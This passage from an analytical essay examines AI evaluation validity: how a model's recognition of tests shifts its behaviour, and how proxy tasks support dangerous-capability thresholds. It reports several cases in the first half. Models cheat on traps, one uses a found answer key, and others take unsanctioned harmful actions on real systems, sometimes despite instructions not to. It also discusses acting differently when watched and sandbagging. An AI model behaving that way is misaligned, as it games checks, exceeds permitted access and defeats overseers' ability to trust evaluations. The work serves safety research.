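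### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it does in deployment. To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to raise or lower recognition while keeping the task the same.

OpenAI and Apollo Research have done this in experiments on covert misbehaviour. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues' summary, suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made covert misbehaviour more common, and adding reasoning about being in an evaluation made it less common. This is direct evidence that $R$ affects the output. Training models against covert misbehaviour also made them more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may come from that awareness. Researchers from the two organisations state in a later post that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations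 in current models (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*).

The effect of recognising a test can differ sharply between one version of a model and the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the start of a task that tempts models to cheat, identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison uses a single task. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of peralice's other traps but exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task, so a low rate of cheating in traps may not carry over to work that doesn't look like a trap.

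Results for the open models are mixed. Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 35 models under several descriptions of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. The rate fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models were responding only to whether they were in a test, these two statements should have had opposite effects. Perhaps both made the models more careful, in which case adding such a statement is a poor way to change $R$ alone.

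Most individual effects were too small to detect, and only 21 of 140 combinations of model and description differed significantly from the plain request. However, one small model complied 30 percentage points more often when the situation was hypothetical. In a separate experiment with a DeepSeek model, a hypothetical description cut outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, but compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because the model gave more ambiguous answers. Different measures of awareness and its effects were also mostly unrelated across models, with only one of 15 correlations significant. A single awareness score would therefore not show how much a model's safety results depend on the test.

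Recognising a test can also distort a model's capability score. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6, during a web research test called BrowseComp, inferred from the style of the questions that it was being tested on a benchmark. It then identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it. This success would not carry over to deployment, because ordinary research questions have no answer key for the model to find.

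### Suspicion caused by the task itself

Souly and colleagues argue that some suspicion does not weaken the inference from test to deployment. They distinguish *task-driven* awareness, which comes from the task itself, from *environment-driven* awareness, which comes from unrealistic users, tools or replies. A request to help change the values of a future model might arouse suspicion anywhere. If the same requests arrive in deployment, they will arouse the same suspicion there, so the test will still represent deployment.

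The diagram supports this argument. Matching the tasks makes task-driven suspicion, represented by $Z \rightarrow R$, the same in both settings, but it doesn't remove environment-driven suspicion, which is represented by the selection node on $R$.

To separate the two, Souly and colleagues collected real sessions in which UK AISI staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model summarised each task, and the researchers ran the same tasks in a simulated version of Claude Code. They then asked models to pick the simulated session out of a pair. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did best, at 62%, and most models did worse than chance. On ordinary coding tasks, the simulated environment therefore contained few clues that models could use to identify it.

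The same models could recognise the safety tests, which gave them opportunities to sabotage research. They often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject as their reason for suspecting a test. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models, and argue that this is still useful evidence about how the models would behave as real research assistants, because the stakes would be just as visible there.

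That conclusion depends on deployment containing such tasks, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that companies probably don't yet use models for many of them. A model's suspicion may also fade in a real project, because weeks of work with the same people and files may give it evidence that the project is real, which a one-session test can't do. It would then face the same kind of request with a different $R$. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident that nobody would catch it, and their tests would miss this.

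The comparison of sessions is also flawed because all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each simulated one came from the model that later judged it. Differences in style between models could have made the simulated session easier or harder to identify.

### Models that took real systems for a simulation

Models can also treat a real situation as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told Claude models in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In seven runs, models took harmful actions on outsiders' real systems.

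The incidents suggest that the models' skills carry over, because the models could do on some real systems what the exercises asked them to do on invented ones. But Anthropic found these runs by searching for incidents, eventually among about 481 million transcripts, so they show only that such success is possible, not how often it happens.

Restraint is harder to judge because it depends on what the models believed about their situation. Anthropic first reported in July that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. By September, it had decided that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to be a sign of real systems. During the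 incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of the evidence.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incidents with edited evidence:

- At one decision point, stronger signs of reality raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said that the system might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from taking the planned action.
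- An unreleased research model backed away in 5.5% of replays from the point where it had recognised a real company. It did so in every replay when Anthropic inserted a statement that the situation was real into its reasoning, and in none when the inserted statement said that the situation was simulated.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that it had permission. Further evidence of reality made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut its rate of engaging with the target from 69% to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero.

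Given these results, $R$ has to include what the model thinks it is allowed to do, as well as whether it thinks the situation is a test or real. Even a large change in what Mythos 5 said about whether the situation was real had no clear effect on what it did. A model could therefore show restraint in a safety test with clear rules but not when it gets mixed signals. Recent activity also matters, since a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

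Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal behaviour this severe. This is a failure of overlap, since none of the tests had combined the conditions that produced the behaviour: a cybersecurity exercise, mixed signs of simulation and reality, and a task with no permitted solution.

Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with those features and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model expressed a belief that the systems or the people were fake, and this time it was correct. The auditing program also tried to provoke bad behaviour. The ranking is some evidence that the newer models are safer, but the percentages are not forecasts of how often the models would cause such harm in deployment. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told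 Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are active.

UK AISI had a separate incident in July, during a test in which it deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the person affected was real and unconnected to the exercise.

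As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person, but it still continued in every sample. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the other six models tested also frequently went ahead in situations that they described as harmful when asked. Asking a model what it considers acceptable is therefore a poor substitute for observing it during a long task.

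Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment evaluation, which generally led models not to attack. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these replays because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

Models thus seem to behave better when they suspect that their conduct is being tested, but may behave worse when they think they are in a harmless simulation. An evaluator who knows only that a model suspected "a test" can't tell whether its rate of misbehaviour underestimates or overestimates the rate in deployment. The incidents support the advice of Järviniemi and colleagues, who recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has correctly said that its surroundings are simulated, since some models also say this in deployment.

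### Realistic prompts, rewriting and awareness rates

The most direct remedy is to make tests resemble real use. OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations looked to GPT-5.2 about as much like tests as the real conversations did, and UK AISI came close to this result for ordinary coding. Dangerous tasks, though, may have no real sessions to compare with. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that some tasks exist only as tests, so nobody can define their deployment context.

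Efforts to stop models from suspecting that they are being tested can also hide their suspicion. In UK AISI's simulated research tasks, the program running the test could go back and try a different approach when a model voiced suspicion. Souly and colleagues note that this might select for runs in which the program misses the suspicion rather than runs without any. They expect the effect to be minor with current models, but it would grow if evaluators searched harder for runs that look free of suspicion.

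Another remedy is to rewrite existing prompts. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to score how closely 371 role-playing prompts resembled real use. A language model wrote seven new versions of each prompt, and the highest-scoring version replaced the original if it scored higher. Across six models, the rate of deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average, though the smallest model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed no significant change.

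Only 26.4% of the selected prompts passed the probe's threshold for resembling real use, up from 14.8% of the originals. Rewriting could also change the task. One original prompt told the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague. In the new version, a user asks how to do this. Xiong and colleagues checked by hand that the intent was the same, but if a model acts out a lie in the role-play and declines to help a user tell one, it may be because the requests differ. In the diagram, the rewrite has changed $Z$ as well as $R$.

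A rewrite can also stop a model from identifying a test without removing the identifying information from the model's internal states. Nayan and colleagues found that after some rewrites, models told test prompts from deployment prompts less accurately than chance, while probes could still separate the two with an AUROC above 0.98. Probes can also pick up formatting, so this doesn't prove that the models still recognised the tests, but it does make a model's wrong answer weak evidence that it didn't.

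Developers can instead leave the test as it is and publish how often the model recognised it. Without an estimate of how recognition affects behaviour, that rate gives only a wide range for how often the model would misbehave if it did not suspect a test. For example, a model that never misbehaves in a test, but suspects it is being tested in 43% of runs, could misbehave in anywhere from 0% to 43% of runs on the same tasks without that suspicion. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, the upper limit is 96%. These limits hold only if the measure catches every run in which suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* says one limitation of its safety case is the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

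cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The complaint is fair, because the missing estimate could change the conclusion. In an illustration from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the acceptable limit is 10%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 points, the rate in deployment is 25%, and the model fails by a wide margin. The 20 points are an assumption, and no published study has measured that number for a current model across the range of its real work.

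Experiments that raise and lower awareness on the same tasks come closest to supplying it. They can show that awareness affects behaviour, but the size of the effect may depend on how researchers changed awareness. For example, a model that reads a line announcing a benchmark might also infer that someone will check for cheating. The estimate may also not hold for later versions of a model. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1 but cut cheating by four-fifths in Fable 5.2.

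## Safety thresholds that rest on proxy tasks

Developers of advanced AI publish *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. To decide whether a model has reached one, they must predict how well people could use it to cause harm. Nobody can test this directly, so developers use proxy tasks, as the Active Site biology trial did by using harmless materials.

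*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three companies word their safety thresholds. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is based on outcomes, and a model crosses it by helping attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold is based on ability, such as automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Anthropic's policy on biological and chemical weapons calls for a compelling argument that the model doesn't significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe, but it doesn't list in advance the tests that would decide this.

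### The inability argument

The usual case for keeping a model below a threshold is an *inability argument*. Let $p(h)$ be the success rate on the proxy task when people use the model in harness $h$, and $q(h)$ the rate on the harmful task. The testers use harness $h_0$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of harnesses that a misuser could obtain. The argument has three premises:

1. *Failure on the proxy*: $p(h_0) \le \varepsilon$. The model rarely succeeds in the test.
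2. *Monotonicity*: $q(h) \le p(h)$ for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$. The harmful task is at least as hard as the proxy.
3. *Full elicitation*: $p(h) \le p(h_0) + \delta$ for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$. No misuser could get much more out of the model than the testers did.

Therefore, $q(h) \le \varepsilon + \delta$. If the model succeeds in at most 2% of proxy attempts and a better harness would add at most 3 percentage points, a misuser would succeed in at most 5% of attempts. Whether 5% is acceptable depends on how many people would try and how much harm each success would do. Anterola and colleagues multiply these three quantities to estimate expected harm.

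Monotonicity replaces the invariance assumptions needed to treat a score as the success rate in another setting. The proxy can differ from the harmful task in many ways, as long as the differences don't make the harmful task easier overall. The company with the spreadsheets relied on the same kind of assumption when it took Model A's success rate to be at most the 30% it achieved on hard tasks.

The assumption is safest when the proxy is a required part of the harmful task. Then $q = p\,r$, where $r$ is the chance of completing the rest of the task once that part is done. Since $r$ can't exceed 1, $q$ can't exceed $p$ for any model. This bound isn't guaranteed when the proxy only looks easier than the harmful task.

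### A harmful task that needs other skills

Suppose that a proxy has one step of looking something up and two of original judgement, while the harmful task has five steps of looking things up and three of calculation. The steps are independent, and the success rates are invented:

| | Looking up | Calculation | Judgement | Whole proxy | Whole harmful task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 90% | 10% | 1% | 56% |
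| Human experts | 60% | 60% | 70% | 29% | 2% |

Experts would say the harmful task is much harder than the proxy, which is true for them. If testers assumed the same was true for the model, they would take its 1% score on the proxy as proof that it can't do the harmful task, although it would complete that task more than half the time. Monotonicity has to hold for the model under test, and human opinions about difficulty are weak evidence that it does.

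People can also supply the skill the model lacks. Experts who used this model to look things up but made the judgements themselves would complete the proxy task 47% of the time. A test of the model alone would not measure this, so the argument has to use success rates for people working with the model.

A proxy task also can't put an upper limit on the overall chance of successful misuse if it copies only one of several possible routes. If a misuser can try two independent routes, one with a 10% chance of success and the other with a 40% chance, the chance that at least one works is 46%. Anterola and colleagues think some stages of a biological attack may have such alternatives, in which case treating each stage as a single obstacle understates the risk.

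### What a failure and a pass each prove

Under monotonicity, the assumption that the harmful task is at least as hard as the proxy, a 1% success rate on the proxy means that the rate on the harmful task is between 0% and 1%. A 90% success rate on the proxy only places the rate on the harmful task between 0% and 90%, which rules out very little. A high proxy score therefore leaves open whether the model is dangerous. To prove danger, the testers would need the opposite assumption, that the proxy is at least as hard as the harmful task.

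A model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the testers used a good enough harness and made enough attempts. If the model fails all ten of ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. Testers would need 59 attempts without a success to bring that limit below 5%.

Once a model passes the available proxy tasks, its developer can no longer base an inability argument on them. The developer can look for a harder proxy, argue that some untested stage would still stop a misuser, or treat the model as dangerous without proof. Anthropic took the last option in 2025 when it provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower biology threshold. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5, saying that it had no "definitive evidence" either way.

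The safety case then depends on the safeguards, which need their own evidence. In an illustrative calculation, Anterola and colleagues estimate that unrestricted public access to a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm from cybercrime. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut misusers' effective access to about 1.5% of the unrestricted level. Most of the inputs are the researchers' guesses, and the estimate leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. But the calculation shows what an auditor would have to measure, such as how often banned users get past identity checks and how often jailbreaks succeed.

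### Anthropic's biology decisions in 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns giving people with basic technical training help with known weapons. CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that, in the company's view, had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human expertise. The company released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

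Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results of an exercise in which teams used the model on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare-earth elements:

- No report so far has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The best overall came from a team of bacteriophage experts.
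- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model.
- The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how novel minor variations were and cited work of only superficial relevance.

The argument that the model lacks the capability rests on its low feasibility scores and poor judgement. These results support the conclusion about CB-2 if developing a novel weapon requires at least as much judgement as these scenarios and the team using the model couldn't supply that judgement itself. The second condition is hard to meet, because CB-2 covers teams with expert support. The estimates of time saved suggest that the model helps substantially, but they are opinions about a hypothetical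 rather than a measured comparison with unaided teams.

The exercise also may not have elicited the model's full capabilities. The teams reported significant problems with the software and tools around the model. If these problems lowered the scores, a team with better software might get more out of the model than the exercise suggests.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't cross CB-2, but asks what result would have changed the decision. He also doubts that the method would predict a sudden jump in ability. Both concerns are reasonable, the first because a threshold with no stated failing score leaves the developer free to interpret each new result as acceptable.

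Earlier decisions were already close. Anthropic called its CB-2 judgement on Claude Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. The April 2026 wording of CB-2 covered significant help to threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", which, taken literally, is hard to distinguish from Anthropic's description of Mythos 5. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic had already said when discussing Claude Opus 4.7 that many models met the literal wording, which it considered a poor match for the risk it had in mind.

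Anthropic updated the novel-weapons threshold in its August 2026 risk report. Correcting a badly worded threshold is sensible, but "below CB-2" may mean different things before and after the change, so readers can't treat the decisions as results on one scale.

Comparing a model with an earlier one is another way to use monotonicity. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research because Sonnet 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This is a good argument if the tests cover every ability that matters and the decision about Mythos 5 was right. It doesn't work for a model that is better than the earlier one. Showing that each new model is only slightly better than the last isn't enough either, because ten successive gains of 20% multiply to more than a sixfold gain.

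### A better indicator for hacking than for biology

To set a common minimum threshold, Anterola and colleagues look for a test that models haven't yet mastered, that others have validated and that bears directly on the harm. Their best candidate for cyberattacks is TLO, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. These are its results for three models, with a budget of 100 million tokens:

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
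|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed the same number of steps on average but differed in how many attacks they completed, although with ten attempts each the difference could be due to chance. TLO is closer to the harmful task than a quiz about hacking is, but it uses a fixed way into the network, and Anterola and colleagues don't regard it as a direct estimate of success in real crime. Nobody has independently replicated it.

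One proposed rule would require stronger safeguards once a model's rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero. The evaluator would fix the harness, token budget and number of attempts in advance. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, the rule requires the lower Clopper–Pearson confidence limit to be above zero. But that limit is above zero after a single success, so one lucky run is always enough. A model that completes 5% of attacks would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

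The paper lists Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5%, but ten attempts without a success are too few to establish that. Agents also get better at cyberattacks with more tokens, so a fixed token budget makes models comparable but doesn't establish that the test elicited their full capability.

A rule shared by developers would still have made a difference in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on TLO but triggered nothing under Anthropic's safety policy, which had no cyber threshold.

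Anterola and colleagues find no biology test that covers the whole process, has been validated by others and still leaves models room to improve. Models already score near the maximum on written questions about planning. They have room to improve on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the best models score about 52%, but it covers only one stage. Anthropic's trials with people come closest to covering the whole process, but outsiders can't replicate them.

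In those trials, the uplift ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below Anthropic's preset warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and the published ratios have no error margins, so neither the rise nor the fall is reliable. It is also possible that Opus 4.6 gave less help than it could because it detected the test.

Analysts can also compare hacking estimates with breach reports and other records of real attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that no comparable record exists. Experts can estimate the chance of completing each stage of such an attack, but they have no data with which to correct those estimates.

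Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a biological threshold would require, without claiming that anyone could apply it yet. The threshold would be met when expert estimates imply that AI has, for example, doubled the chance of completing all the stages. They argue that better planning alone would leave this overall chance unchanged, so the increase would have to come mainly from the practical stages.

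Their own formula, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage, implies otherwise. Suppose planning succeeds 30% of the time and everything after it 2% of the time, for an overall chance of 0.6%. If AI raises planning to 90%, the overall chance triples to 1.8%. The practical stages keep the overall chance low, but they don't limit the factor by which better planning raises it. A threshold based on doubling the overall chance should therefore count gains in planning, while a threshold based on the chance itself would need an estimate of how hard the practical stages are.

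### What the EU Code asks of providers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter covers evaluations of models that pose systemic risks. It calls for internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and elicitation that is at least state of the art. Testers should match what relevant misusers could realistically get out of the model, and use the tools and software it is expected to be used with. They should also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming (*sandbagging*).

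The Code doesn't express these duties in the language of transportability. For an inability argument, they would translate roughly as follows:

| The Code asks for | The provider would have to show |
|---|---|
| Internal validity | The scorer is accurate, there are enough attempts, and the limit $\varepsilon$ includes sampling error |
| External validity | The differences between proxy and harmful task can't, taken together, raise the success rate |
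| Elicitation that matches misusers | Tests with several harnesses and budgets support the limit $\delta$ |
| Little risk of deception | The model performs as well when it suspects a test as when it doesn't |
| Reproducibility | Another team with a full record of the system gets similar results |

External validity is the hardest of these to show, and benchmark scores alone would not establish it, however many a provider reported. The provider could list every known difference between the proxy and the harmful task in a selection diagram and explain whether each would raise or lower the success rate, and why. If even one difference might make the harmful task easier, monotonicity would be in doubt unless the provider could show that the other differences outweigh it.

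Legal duties can be weaker outside Europe. Anterola and colleagues note that California's SB-53 penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not for failing to meet a standard shared by all companies. They see the EU Code as one possible way to establish an enforceable common threshold.

### Sound steps that don't make a sound argument

Reynolds objects to safety and performance claims that join separate studies into one argument. His *non-composition principle* states that support for each of two inferences doesn't automatically support the conclusion of running one after the other:

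$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1).$$

A safety argument that combines two studies can lack good enough evidence for its intended use if the conclusion of one study isn't about the systems, people or outcomes that the other starts from. For example, a biology safety case might cite the Active Site trial, where novices gained little from mid-2025 models in a laboratory, and an exercise in which teams using Mythos 5.2 wrote reports with low feasibility scores. Neither study shows what an expert team with Mythos 5.2 could do in a laboratory.

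An argument can also fail when the studies do meet. Let $B$ be a model's benchmark score, $D$ the grade that experts give its plan and $Z$ success in the laboratory. Then

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\,P(D=d \mid B).$$

A study that relates grades to success gives $P(Z \mid D)$, which can replace $P(Z \mid D, B)$ only if the benchmark score adds no information about success once the grade is known. Suppose that, with older models, 40% of plans graded feasible succeed and 2% of rejected plans succeed. Experts grade 10% of a new model's plans as feasible, so the predicted success rate is 5.8%. But if the new model's rejected plans have smaller faults, and 15% of them succeed, the true rate is 17.5%, even though the experts used the same grades throughout.

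The principle is correct, but it doesn't refute every inability argument. If the three premises concern the same model, people and harnesses, their inequalities can be combined. The doubts about each premise still add up. If each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true could be as low as 70%. A developer that reports strong evidence for each premise separately should also report its confidence in all of them together.

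Testing the intended use directly removes the need to infer from a proxy. In a hypothetical example from Reynolds, a law firm will accept errors in up to 3% of reviewed memos. One error in 200 memos gives an upper confidence limit of 2.35% on the error rate, so the evidence supports that use. Under harder conditions, two errors in 200 give a limit of 3.11%, so he classes the result as unresolved. Direct tests are impossible for biological weapons, but regulators could still adopt the "unresolved" category. For a model that has failed ten attempts at a proxy task, that label would be more accurate than "unable".

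### When the evidence doesn't settle the decision

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, start from the decision instead of the score. They group all candidates with identical benchmark results. A benchmark is *complete* for a decision if, within each group, the same decision is right for every candidate. If two candidates in a group require different decisions, no statistic calculated from their benchmark results can tell them apart.

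In a simulation, prediction intervals contained the benchmark's measured response 94.98% of the time, but a different, unmeasured response only 10.07% of the time. This shows that reliable predictions of one response can be useless for another. The size of the drop doesn't estimate how badly any real AI benchmark would do, because the researchers chose how far the unmeasured response departed from the measured ones.

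Intervals that allowed for the unmeasured part raised coverage to 94.91%. Calculating them requires a limit on how large that part could be. The researchers knew this limit because they had built the simulation, but a safety evaluator would have to justify it from outside the benchmark, as in the method of Felekis and colleagues. When the unmeasured part was largest, knowing the measured responses exactly settled the decision for only 45.4% of candidates.

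Most of the study's real data come from chemistry and materials science. In Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests, Mansouri and Arai used seven test results to predict an eighth, and 97.9% of the groups contained compounds with different results on the eighth. Choosing the most common result in each group was wrong for only 1.19% of compounds, largely because nearly all the compounds have the same result. The seven tests removed only about 15% of the errors that would come from predicting that result for every compound. A safety test could likewise be right about most models and still miss the few dangerous ones.

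Their procedure cut the errors to 0.027%, but it decided only 0.66% of compounds from the seven results and ordered the eighth test, which measures the answer directly, for the rest. A regulator can ask for direct measurement with ordinary software, and to some extent with simulated networks, but not with a pathogen.

Monotonicity limits how much models with the same low proxy score can differ on the harmful task. If they all score 1% on the proxy, each completes the harmful task at most 1% of the time, so one decision can suit them all. Without monotonicity, the group could include one model that completes the harmful task 56% of the time and another that never does. Models that score 90% remain a mixed group even with monotonicity, because their success rates on the harmful task can still differ widely.

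Regulators can still make a decision when the group is mixed. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends that when evidence supports only a range of values, regulators ask whether an action is justified throughout that range. If a model's success rate on a harmful task could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, strong safeguards may be justified at every plausible value, while unrestricted release would be justified only if the rate were near 0%.
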